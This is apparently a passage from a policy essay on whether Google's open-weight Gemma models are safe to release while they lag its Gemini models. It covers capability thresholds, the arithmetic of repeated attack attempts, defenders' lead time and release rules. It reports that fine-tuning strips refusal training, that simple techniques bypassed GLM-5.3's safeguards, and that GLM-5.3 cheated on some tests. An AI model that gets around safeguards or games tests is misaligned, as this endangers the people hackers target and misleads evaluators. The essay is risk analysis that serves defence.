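In symbols, let G₁, G₂ and so on be Gemini's abilities relevant to some crime, g₁, g₂ and so on be Gemma's, and R be the risk that a set of abilities creates. If more ability never lowers the risk, then:

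if gᵢ ≤ Gᵢ for every i, then R(g) ≤ R(G) < danger level

The condition is demanding because it must hold for every i, so a lower average for Gemma isn't enough. The argument also can't clear Gemma if Gemini is above the danger level, because Gemma could then be on either side of it. Google would have to test Gemma to find out.

For Gemma 3, the argument was fairly strong. Gemini 2.0 Pro beat Gemma 3 27B on all ten tests in the team's comparison, and no Gemini model had yet reached an alert threshold. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the first to reach one, came out about two weeks after Gemma 3.

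### The thresholds that Gemini has reached

Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for hacking, which Google sets below the critical capability level as an early warning. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that explores several lines of reasoning at once, reached the alert thresholds for both hacking and weapons. Gemini 3 Pro also exceeded the hacking threshold. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's own card, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro did too.

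| Model | Date of Google's finding | Hacking | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | By August 2025 | Alert threshold reached; critical level not reached | Alert threshold not reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | Alert threshold reached; critical level not reached | Alert threshold reached; critical level undecided at first, later ruled out |
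| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Alert threshold reached; critical level not reached | Alert threshold not reached, under revised rules |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Alert threshold reached; critical level not reached | – |

Google's main hacking test includes 12 hard challenges, such as writing an attack that exploits a known flaw. The most any Gemini 2.5 model solved was 6, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. Google then tried Gemini 3 Pro on 13 newer challenges that each simulate a whole attack, with several stages of scouting and breaking in. It completed none of them from start to finish, and Google concluded that the model was still below the critical level.

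Google could still argue that Gemini was below the critical levels, at least up to Gemini 3 Pro, and that a Gemma model with weaker abilities in every area was below them too. But the margin for error had shrunk. If the critical level for hacking is 100 and Gemini is at 50, Gemma could be much better at hacking than expected and still be well short of it. If Gemini is at 90, Gemma could reach the critical level by being only slightly better than expected.

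An alert about an open-weight model is also harder to act on. When Gemini 2.5 set off the hacking alert, Google added safeguards and tested more often. Neither would help with copies of Gemma that people already have. People can keep improving those copies with new tools and further training, and Google won't get to test the results.

The meaning of "below the alert threshold" also changed between August and November 2025. Under version 2.0 of the framework, the critical level for weapons depended on whether a model could significantly help someone with few resources cause mass casualties. In version 3.0, Google put more weight on the additional harm it would expect in the real world and less on the model's abilities in isolation. Gemini 3 Pro didn't reach the revised alert threshold, even though it did better than Deep Think on questions about cloning DNA and about as well on a virology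 troubleshooting test. Google DeepMind describes the new method as better calibrated to real harm, and it may be.

Google assessed Gemini 4 against both the critical levels and the lower tracked levels that it added in April 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating parts of the work. Google still restricted access to Argon, and it gave Carbon to cyber defenders first, as Constantin reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (2026). A decision that Gemini 4 is safe enough for selected users doesn't show that an equally capable Gemma is safe enough for everybody.

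### Safeguards that don't come with the download

Google's approval of a Gemini model is evidence about Gemma only if it rests on what the model can do, but the approval of Deep Think rested on safeguards. In tests before Google added those safeguards, the model gave useful help at some stages of some weapons scenarios. On 1 August 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that it needed more study to decide whether the model had reached the critical level. Google released it anyway, relying on an internal safety case for its safeguards, which included blocking dangerous answers, monitoring for serious misuse, and restricting or disabling abusive accounts. Google also reported that it protected the weights to the standard required for a model at that critical level.

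By November, Google had concluded that Deep Think was below the critical level. Releasing it before knowing this was defensible because Google hosted the model and could have tightened the safeguards or withdrawn it if it had turned out to be above that level. If Google had published an equally capable Gemma that August on the strength of Deep Think's approval, nobody would have known whether Gemma was above the critical level, and Google could not have taken it back.

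A downloaded model has no such monitoring or account bans, and anyone with the weights can remove its refusal training by training the model further. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is more durable, and the Gemma 3 team reported doing considerable filtering of this kind.

Google DeepMind writes that Gemini 3 Pro will analyse publicly known security flaws and discuss defensive programming, but that its safeguards should stop answers that give concrete help with an attack. Whoever owns a copy of Gemma decides which answers to block, if any.

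Gemini 3 Pro's capability results were enough for approval because Google found the model below every critical level. Google still deployed safeguards against hacking and weapons misuse as a precaution, and judged that the hacking safeguards substantially reduced the risk. An equally capable Gemma would pose the risk without that reduction.

### When a weaker model is better at something

A model can be weaker overall and still do better on a dangerous task. Deep Think beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on all four general tests in its model card, including by 13 points on Humanity's Last Exam, but it solved 4 of the 12 hard hacking challenges, two fewer than the best Gemini 2.5 result.

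The number of attempts may explain this. Google counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once. It gave Deep Think 50 attempts at each hard challenge, Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 200. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving the challenge in *N* attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

A model that succeeds in 1 per cent of attempts has about a 40 per cent chance of solving the challenge at least once in 50 attempts, 63 per cent in 100 and 87 per cent in 200.

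The same arithmetic matters for Gemma, because the owner of a copy decides how often to try. Suppose Gemini succeeds in 2 per cent of attempts and Gemma in 1 per cent. Gemini then has a 64 per cent chance of solving the challenge at least once in 50 attempts, while Gemma has an 87 per cent chance in 200. Extra attempts would help less in a live attack, where failures might alert the target, than in work an attacker can do in private, such as searching a downloaded program for flaws.

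General ability is also a poor guide to some skills other than hacking. Gemini 3 Pro is stronger than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it often scored lower on Google DeepMind's tests of stealth and situational awareness. Gemma 4 models show similar reversals. In the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, the 12B model trails the 26B at science and programming but leads it by 4 points on Terminal-Bench Hard and by 11 on simulated customer service for a telecoms company. The 12B model also accepts audio, unlike the two larger models. Even thorough tests of the largest Gemma model would not completely cover the smaller ones.

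Other people can then specialise the model, as they have in the many existing variants of Gemma. Google also does this with its drug-response model, CellGemma, a version of Gemma 4 for a task that most general-purpose models are never trained for. A specialised Gemma may be better at its narrow task than the Gemini model that Google tested. Specialisation has limits, since a small model has less room for new knowledge and good training data on weapons is hard to find. But hacking data is easier to get, and a program can check whether an attack worked.

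Test results also depend on the software around the model. Google gave Gemini 3 Pro a web search tool and let it take more steps than earlier models were allowed, and it cautioned that this made the scores hard to compare with those of earlier generations. People will build better tools for Gemma after its release, so a test of Gemini with the tools of 2025 may underestimate what Gemma can do in 2027.

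### Gemma 4 31B as a worked example

Gemma 4 31B, released in April 2026, performs about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro on general tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached Google's hacking alert threshold by August 2025, but the evidence doesn't show that Gemma 4 31B has reached it too.

| Test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 21.6 | 37.5 | 19.5 |
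| LiveCodeBench version 6 | 74.2 | – | 80.0 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 26.5 | – | 36.4 |
| Hard hacking challenges, out of 12 | 6 (best Gemini 2.5 result) | 11 | Not published |
| Simulated whole attacks, out of 13 | – | 0 | Not published |

The Terminal-Bench scores come from Artificial Analysis and the others from Google. The two LiveCodeBench scores may cover different sets of problems.

Gemma 4 is probably below the critical level for hacking, because Gemini 3 Pro, which is clearly the stronger model in general, failed all 13 simulated attacks. Gemma 4 would have to be far better at hacking than its other results suggest to succeed at any of them. This is the kind of inference Google intended the heuristic for, and it is the best argument that releasing Gemma 4 was reasonable.

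There is also good reason to suspect that Gemma 4 would come close to the alert threshold that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached. Gemma 4 does at least as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro in programming and computer use, both of which are useful for hacking.

Gemma 4 might still not reach the threshold. Google's hacking challenges also cover gathering information about a target, building attack tools and staying hidden, which general tests barely test. Deep Think scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on general tests but did no better on the hard challenges. So Gemma 4 could match Gemini 2.5 Pro on general tests and still solve either fewer or more of the hard challenges.

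Under the revised framework, a score of 6 might no longer be enough to reach the alert threshold. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the threshold under version 2.0, but under version 3.0, Google DeepMind says the jump from 6 solved challenges to 11 took Gemini 3 Pro over it. Even if Gemma 4 did reach the threshold, Google would have a reason to investigate further, not proof that the model could cause severe harm.

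Weapons are less of a worry in this example, because Gemini 2.5 Pro never reached that alert threshold. Panoplia Laboratories also ran a randomised laboratory trial in which novices attempted work related to a biological threat, some with the help of language models including Gemini 2.5 Pro and others with only the internet. Google counted the preliminary results among its evidence that Gemini 3 Pro would not give such people enough help to cause severe harm. The trial is weak evidence about Gemini 3 Pro, because it used an older and less capable model. It may be more informative about Gemma 4, which is closer to Gemini 2.5 Pro in general ability and often makes up facts.

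Google could settle much of the uncertainty about hacking by running its existing challenges on Gemma 4. Giving Gemma the same 100 attempts at each hard challenge as Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a limit of 40 steps per attempt, would take 1,200 attempts and at most 48,000 steps. Google trained the model on 10,240 chips, so it could easily run a test of this size.

Google has made this kind of check before. It ran its weapons tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro and judged the final version not materially more capable, but still ran limited extra tests on the final version as a precaution. The Gemma 3 team also made an exception to its own heuristic and tested weapons knowledge because the model had improved at science. By the same reasoning, Google should have tested Gemma 4 for hacking, because Gemma's score on Terminal-Bench Hard rose from 4 to 36 between the third and fourth generations.

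Google may have tested Gemma 4 directly for severe risks. The Gemma 4 team claims that the model went through the same safety evaluations as Gemini. If those included the hacking and weapons tests, Google has direct evidence about Gemma 4 and doesn't need to rely on tests of Gemini. Google published Gemini 3 Pro's results on weapons, hacking, manipulation, AI research and misalignment, but the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* contains results only for content safety. Google does not appear to have published any severe-risk results for Gemma 4 elsewhere, including in the model card.

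The content-safety results don't fill this gap. The team was right to test Gemma 4 without safety filters, but the model still had its refusal training, so a low rate of policy violations mainly shows that it usually declines harmful requests, not whether it could carry them out if someone removed the refusals. Deep Think was the first Gemini model to reach the alert threshold for weapons, even though it scored 16.3 percentage points better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on an automated content-safety test.

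## How much time a delay gives defenders

The best argument for keeping Gemma behind Gemini is that the delay gives people time to prepare. When a dangerous ability appears first in a closed model, the developer can watch how people misuse it and withdraw access. Everyone else can learn what the ability does before anyone can download a comparable model. Google appears never to have made this argument for Gemma in writing, though it would explain why Hassabis suggested waiting about a year.

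### What people can do with the time

A company that hosts a model can learn from its misuse. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Saxe mentions two Anthropic reports on how attackers worked with AI, one of them about the first AI-orchestrated espionage campaign. A developer could hardly write such a report about a model that attackers run on their own machines.

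The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the gap between the best models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". She argues that reaching a new level of ability for the first time takes enormous computing power, but matching it soon becomes much cheaper. Something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip within a couple of years, she writes. Controls would therefore have to become ever more invasive to keep a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid, away from criminals indefinitely. But a government that sees the ability in a closed model knows roughly what is coming and can prepare.

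To prepare for cyber attacks, Toner suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best available models into defensive software, and planning how to recover from a large attack. She thinks developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying when an ability becomes widely available, and researchers can lengthen it by getting better at forecasting dangerous abilities. She considers the usual lag between closed models and their open equivalents valuable because it lengthens the buffer. Google's practice with Gemma contributes to that lag, though Toner does not discuss Gemma.

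*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar case. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI ability at a given level of availability. In the formula for marginal risk used earlier, adaptation lowers *p*, the chance that a criminal who has the model succeeds. Waiting doesn't lower *p* by itself, so if nobody uses the extra year to prepare, the same harm happens a year later.

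### How long is long enough

Suppose a closed model shows a dangerous ability, and an equivalent open-weight model comes out *L* months later. Defenders need *D* months to notice the danger, build a defence and get it to the people who need it. Then:

unprotected period = D − L months, or zero if L is at least D

The delay removes the danger only if it is longer than the time defences need. If defences take six months, a twelve-month delay leaves six months to spare, while a four-month delay leaves people unprotected for two months. The shorter delay still helps a little, since people would be unprotected for six months without it, but two months is plenty of time for a criminal with a working attack to use it.

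In this formula, *L* is the time from when any company's closed model first shows an ability to when any company releases an equivalent open-weight model. This usually differs from Gemma's lag behind Gemini, so Google's own delay matters mostly when no other developer has released a comparable open-weight model.

For hacking, *L* seems to have shrunk to the four to seven months that AISI estimated in mid-2026. AISI described this gap as time for defenders to prepare. One of its tests was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Each long attempt cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Opus.

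CAISI also matched GLM-5.2 with a closed model four months older. AISI's published comparison covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro but not Gemma.

### A year covers more progress than it used to

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it is expected to complete half the time. Length means the time a human expert needs, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

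In January, METR (2026) described its original finding that the best models' time horizons had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. By November, the doubling time was about 3.6 months, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The progress that fits into a given lag is:

growth in time horizon = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

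At the new rate, twelve months contain 12 ÷ 3.6 = 3.33 doublings, and 2 to the power of 3.33 is about 10.

| Doubling time | Growth in 4 months | Growth in 12 months | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | ×1.5 | ×3.3 | 23 months |
| 3.6 months | ×2.2 | ×10 | 12 months |

Kinniment and colleagues put the longest time horizon of any public model at 27 hours. On the current trend, a model four months behind would have a horizon of 12.5 hours, and a model twelve months behind would have one of about 2.7 hours. On the older, slower trend, a model twelve months behind would have a horizon of about 8 hours.

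So a fixed delay covers a growing difference in ability. This partly helps defenders, because if they can use the newest closed model while attackers are limited to one from a year ago, their advantage in tools is much larger than it used to be. But they also have more to prepare for, because closed models now go through more than three doublings a year instead of fewer than two, and the work of a hospital's IT department, for example, does not speed up at the same rate.

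A fixed difference in ability has the opposite problem, because it gives defenders less time as progress speeds up. If Google promised to keep Gemma's time horizon at a tenth of Gemini's, the delay would have been 23 months at the old rate and would be 12 at the new one. If the doubling time fell to two months, the delay would be less than seven. Google has made no such promise, but it could make the same mistake by judging Gemma's distance from Gemini on a chart of test scores, where the gap could stay the same while the delay halved.

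### How far to trust the doubling time

The growth rate looks fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. An error of 10 per cent in either direction in the 3.6-month figure would put a year's growth between 8 and 13 times. The time horizons of individual models were much less certain.

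Progress could still slow down. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's January update, estimated growth of about ten times a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure is almost exactly ten times a year, so growth had not yet slowed.

A tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete is hard to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above half an hour, increasing task length by the same factor adds closer to the same amount of difficulty each time. Even then, being able to complete tasks ten times as long does not make a model ten times as dangerous.

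Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the trend exaggerates progress on real work. He compared estimates based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the METR-based task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If real hacking is as messy as research inside these companies, defenders have more time than the table suggests. But some hacking tasks are closer to METR's tests than to office work, because a program can immediately check whether an attack has succeeded.

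METR's published list of measured models includes open-weight models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and OpenAI, but none from the Gemma family. The calculation therefore shows how much progress occurs during a lag of a given length, but doesn't measure Gemma itself.

### The head start before GLM-5.3

The release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 tested the argument for delay in practice. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits by itself from start to finish. (An exploit is a program or technique that takes advantage of a security flaw.) Anthropic expected other models to catch up, so it gave access only to selected defenders through a scheme called Project Glasswing. These defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities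 in critical software.

The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities, and it held back the weights for two weeks while it worked on safety and security, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Only chosen security partners could use the model during those two weeks. Z.ai then published the weights under a permissive licence, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. Defenders therefore had a little under five months, including Z.ai's two weeks, between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

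GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview seem to be close in ability. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. The security company Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 and saw it succeed at multi-stage attacks. But *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model broke instructions in other tests and got some correct answers by cheating. Some of its scores may therefore overstate its skill.

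Anthropic published its analysis of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests, but never worked against Claude models with safeguards in place. They concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, though they acknowledged that it can also help defenders. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. But its finding about safeguards is plausible, since anyone who downloads a model can train it to stop refusing requests.

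The reporters Baptista and Chen write that Z.ai had already said at the launch that it wanted small security teams and open-source developers to have advanced defensive tools, rather than leaving those tools to a few companies with closed models. Delay does put some defenders at a disadvantage. Project Glasswing gave a head start to the defenders Anthropic had chosen, and everyone else had to wait for the fixes.

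The best-known reply to Anthropic came from Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects. On 6 October he pointed out that GLM-5.3 had been available for more than a month and that there was little public evidence that much had changed. He also suggested that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April. In his view, predictions of a catastrophe from open-weight models could be disproved by events, and it looked as if they would be.

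A month without a known disaster is some evidence against the most alarming predictions. It is weaker evidence against ordinary harm, because successful hackers try not to be noticed and victims may take months to work out what happened. Saxe worries about this slower kind of harm. He expects criminals to manage teams of AI agents that break into networks and spread through them, using privately run models at least as good as GLM-5.2.

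### The disclosures of October 2026

Later in October, companies and researchers disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities that people began calling the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, names a flaw called PHP2Shell and another in GitLab, a service for storing and managing code. He describes the wave of disclosures as the moment when AI's cyber risks started to materialise, and cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the specialists who respond to attacks were struggling to keep up.

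Lambert still largely stood by his earlier argument, but he was now nervous about it and said he should have explained what he meant by "fine". He expected that the industry would be forced into an expensive change in how it deals with software, and he gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability without exaggerating. He still thought talk of an "actual disaster" went too far. He wrote that the chaos had so far been confined to organisations that run large digital products, and that public infrastructure had not gone down.

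The wave of disclosures is hard to interpret as evidence about delay. A disclosure means someone has found and reported a flaw, so a sudden rise could show that defenders are using their new tools well. The rise also shows how many flaws were still unrepaired when GLM-5.3 came out. Project Glasswing's 10,000 vulnerabilities are flaws that defenders found, and the number doesn't show how many they had fixed or how many users had installed the fixes. Lambert doesn't establish whether closed models, open models or people found the October flaws.

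Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw is. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) give the details of the Firefox experiment described earlier in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. They allowed GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours for each attack, and its fastest success took 12 hours. Firefox's other protections blocked some of the early attempts, so the model combined the published flaw with one that nobody had reported. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed that second flaw on 27 October. The same approach failed against Google's Chrome browser, even though the team spent about $100,000 on computing.

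Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week. If a fix is public for seven days before users get it, an attacker who needs two days to turn it into an exploit has five left to use it. Keeping open models several months behind can't close this gap, because developers publish new fixes all the time, but it can give developers time to change their habits. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to go out, and moving them from test versions to ordinary users faster.

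None of this evidence concerns Gemma. In September, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking, so Gemma 4 was not what ended the defenders' head start. There appears to be no public evidence that anyone used Gemma in the October events, or that defenders have used the months between the release of a Gemini model and its Gemma equivalent to prepare.

### Patches take weeks, vaccines take years

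Mozilla can write a fix once and send it to about 200 million Firefox users within weeks. For software like this, even a four-month delay can be useful if developers start work straight away.

Other equipment takes much longer to fix. A specialist named Gallagher, quoted in SecureWorld's *Alert*, warns that owners of security cameras, door-access panels and heating systems often don't know what they have connected to their networks, and rarely update it. If nobody ever updates a camera, the length of Google's delay makes no difference to its security.

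Biological defences take even longer, because people have to develop, test, manufacture and deliver physical things. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December. That was the fastest vaccine development in history, but giving half of the world's population a first dose took most of 2021. A twelve-month delay would have been long enough to develop the vaccine but not to distribute it. The developers also knew which virus they were fighting, whereas people warned that AI can help make pathogens wouldn't know which one to expect.

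For this reason, several of Toner's suggestions would work against many diseases. They include a universal flu vaccine, drugs that work against a wide range of viruses, stocks of protective equipment, better disease monitoring, and checks on who orders synthetic DNA. She does not estimate how long they would take. Buying masks might take months if a government had the money, but scientists have been trying for decades to make a universal flu vaccine.

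Attackers would also be slower in biology than in software, because they would need materials, equipment and practical skill. An attack would not follow within days of a model's release, which gives defenders some extra time.

Soon after OpenAI reported in 2025 that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with creating known biological threats, Toner thought the adaptation buffer for that threat had already begun. If she was right, a one-year delay starting then has already run out. Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) write in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* that AI developers and government institutes now treat a major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible possibility.

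In May 2026, Hassabis predicted that AI could accelerate chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats within the next year to year and a half, according to Fast Company's *Demis Hassabis isn't shying away from AI's biggest questions* (2026). He was talking about AI in general and did not mention Gemma. Among other remedies, he proposed that all the leading laboratories build monitoring systems, some of which would be of little use once people run a model on their own computers.

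Suppose closed models reach that point in November 2027, at the end of Hassabis's range. An equivalent open model would be available in March 2028 if the best open models were four months behind, or in November 2028 if they were twelve months behind. Nobody has shown that either lag applies to biology, and AISI warns against extending its hacking results to other abilities. But in both cases, most of the time to prepare would come from acting on the warning. Defenders who began work in May 2026 would have 22 or 30 months, while those who waited for a closed model to demonstrate the danger would have only four or twelve.

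## Choosing between relative position and a fixed danger limit

Google could decide whether to release a Gemma model in two basic ways. A relative rule would allow release if stronger models already existed. A fixed limit would allow release only if the model could not do certain dangerous things, such as carry out a whole cyberattack or guide a novice through making a biological weapon.

The two rules often produce the same decision. They differ when a model trails others but is dangerous, or leads others but is harmless.

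| | Below the danger limit | Above the danger limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Trailing** (stronger models exist) | Both rules: release | Relative rule: release. Fixed limit: withhold |
| **Leading** (no stronger model exists) | Relative rule: withhold. Fixed limit: release | Both rules: withhold |

A trailing model can be dangerous if the models ahead of it are. Suppose Google finished a Gemma model slightly worse at hacking than GLM-5.3, which Anthropic thinks significantly helps malicious hackers. Google could release it under the relative rule, because people can already download GLM-5.3, but a strict limit on hacking ability would block the release.

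Conversely, if nobody else had published any weights by the time Google finished Gemma 2, the relative rule would have blocked its release, even though the model failed every self-replication task Google gave it.

If Google withholds a harmless model, users go without something useful, but Google can still publish the weights later, whereas it can't take back the weights of a dangerous model once it has released them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call this asymmetry one of the defining features of managing open-weight risk. Their framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3.

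The total risk still grows if every developer in turn defends the relative rule by arguing that a trailing model adds little harm.

The relative rule also depends on which models Google compares Gemma with. Gemma has trailed Gemini in every generation, so if the comparison includes Gemini, Gemma always passes, however dangerous both become. The rule can stop a release only if Google compares Gemma with other open-weight models instead.

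### Where the Gemma models fall

The next table compares the largest Gemma model of each generation with the open-weight models of its time. It uses Google's critical capability levels as the fixed limit, although Google had not published any when the first Gemma came out.

| Generation | Position among open models | Evidence about the limit | Likely case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Behind larger models | Tests of Gemini 1.0 | Trailing, probably below |
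| Gemma 2 | Behind larger models, according to Google | Weak results on hard hacking and replication tasks; low weapons knowledge | Trailing, below |
| Gemma 3 | Second-highest Arena rating | Low weapons knowledge; no Gemini model had reached an alert threshold | Close to leading, probably below |
| Gemma 4 | Roughly level with the best | Gemini 3 Pro completed none of 13 simulated attacks | Close to leading, probably below |

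The evidence for the first generation comes from Google's report *Gemini* (2023). The strongest models could solve entry-level hacking challenges, but all of them struggled when a task needed longer planning. Experts also judged the models' answers to 50 hostile questions on each of biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and Google concluded that the models were unlikely to give information that would lead to catastrophic harm. Gemma was probably weaker than the best of these models. But if some of the reassuring answers were refusals, they are weaker evidence about a model that anyone can retrain.

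There is no good evidence that Google has released a Gemma model above its own critical capability levels. Gemma 3 came closest to leading other models while being harmless, especially among those that run on a single graphics card.

Gemma 4 is much harder to judge against a fixed limit if that limit should be lower for open-weight models than for hosted ones. Tse and colleagues argue that it should, because more people can modify an open model and nobody controls how they use it. If Google used Gemini's alert threshold for hacking as the limit, Gemma 4 could pass the relative rule but fail the fixed limit, because it may have reached that threshold.

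### How Thinking Machines and Anthropic approach the choice

Thinking Machines, the AI company led by Mira Murati, released the weights of its model Inkling in July 2026. Inkling has about 1 trillion parameters, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*. About two weeks later, on 31 July, the company explained its thinking in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*.

Its approach has two questions. One is whether the model is safe, which covers the harmful tasks it can complete, how accessible it is, and what happens if someone removes its guardrails. The other is whether the ecosystem is ready, meaning whether organisations can patch their systems early or catch attacks in progress, and whether researchers are building better defences. If the answers are not good enough, the company can widen access in stages. It can start with a small group of users on a monitored service,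 then admit the public, and let customers fine-tune copies that stay on its servers. It would publish the weights last, and may never do so for a particular model.

Thinking Machines tested Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small in three ways:

- Its own staff tested knowledge of weapons and hacking and whether the models could put it to use. They also tried general misuse, and harmful prompts in text, images and audio across 17 languages.
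- Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. FAR.AI covered weapons and hacking, Apollo Research covered scheming and sabotage, Scale AI covered general misuse, and Handshake AI covered conversations with vulnerable users.
- A fine-tuning study tried to bring out the worst the models could do.

The company found that both models' results on its internal tests were similar to those of other open-weight models. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what those models already posed.

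This is much more than Google has described for Gemma 4, and the fine-tuning study is especially relevant because criminals can fine-tune models too. But Thinking Machines still based its final decision mostly on how Inkling compared with other models. It wrote that not advancing the dangerous frontier is "important but not sufficient", and it also considered whether Inkling made harmful abilities easier to use. It did not name a level of danger that would have stopped the release regardless of what other models could do. The comparison group was also not entirely independent of Inkling. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company used data generated by open models, including Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of Inkling's training.

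Thinking Machines admits that its approach is not yet a complete standard. It still has to work out what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, what should halt progress, and how to measure readiness.

Dario Amodei's position is closer to a fixed limit. In his July post for Anthropic, he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and opposed banning open models as a category. He proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would determine whether a model is dangerous, covering hacking, biology and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). He welcomed industry proposals that would exempt less capable models.

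Amodei wrote that testing should establish whether openness adds risk and whether developers can reduce it. He did not say what result should block a release, or whether an open model should have to meet a lower limit than a closed one. His approach is sensible, but ordinary tests of a finished model aren't enough. Someone also has to estimate what people will do with the weights over several years.

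### When the EU accepts a comparison

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out in some detail when a company may rely on comparison with other models. The code is a voluntary way for companies to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, its safety chapter concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk".

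Gemma 3 was probably too small to count. The law presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For Gemma 3 27B, this gives 6 × 27 billion × 14 trillion, or about 2.3 × 10²⁴, less than a quarter of the threshold. Gemma 4 31B would have needed about 54 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, notes that Google hasn't published that model's token count. The estimate leaves out any computing used for a teacher model.

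The code's conditions are still useful for thinking about Gemma. As reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they let a company treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It must do this separately for each risk, so a comparison that works for biological weapons may fail for hacking. The new model qualifies if:

1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the harm could happen.
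2. The new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin, on short tests of general ability and of abilities specific to that risk. The company may disregard minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
3. The company knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially increase the risk, and has no other reason to think the risk has grown.

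The reference model must itself have gone through a full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the EU's AI Office must have received the report. A model already on the market when the chapter came out in July 2025 is exempt from this requirement. The company must also know enough about the reference model. Under the code, a company that built the model is assumed to know enough. Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

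A successful comparison saves the company some expensive work. The company doesn't have to bring in independent testers, give outside evaluators free access after release, or publish a summary of its report on the model. But it must still decide whether the new model's risk is acceptable and justify the comparison to the AI Office.

Gemma 4 31B would have trouble meeting these conditions with a Gemini model as the reference. Gemini 2.5 Pro was on the market before July 2025, but Gemma 4 seems better at some skills useful for hacking. Gemini 3 Pro is stronger overall, but Google has published no hacking scores for Gemma 4 to compare with Gemini's. Gemma's weights are also public, which creates a different path to harm.

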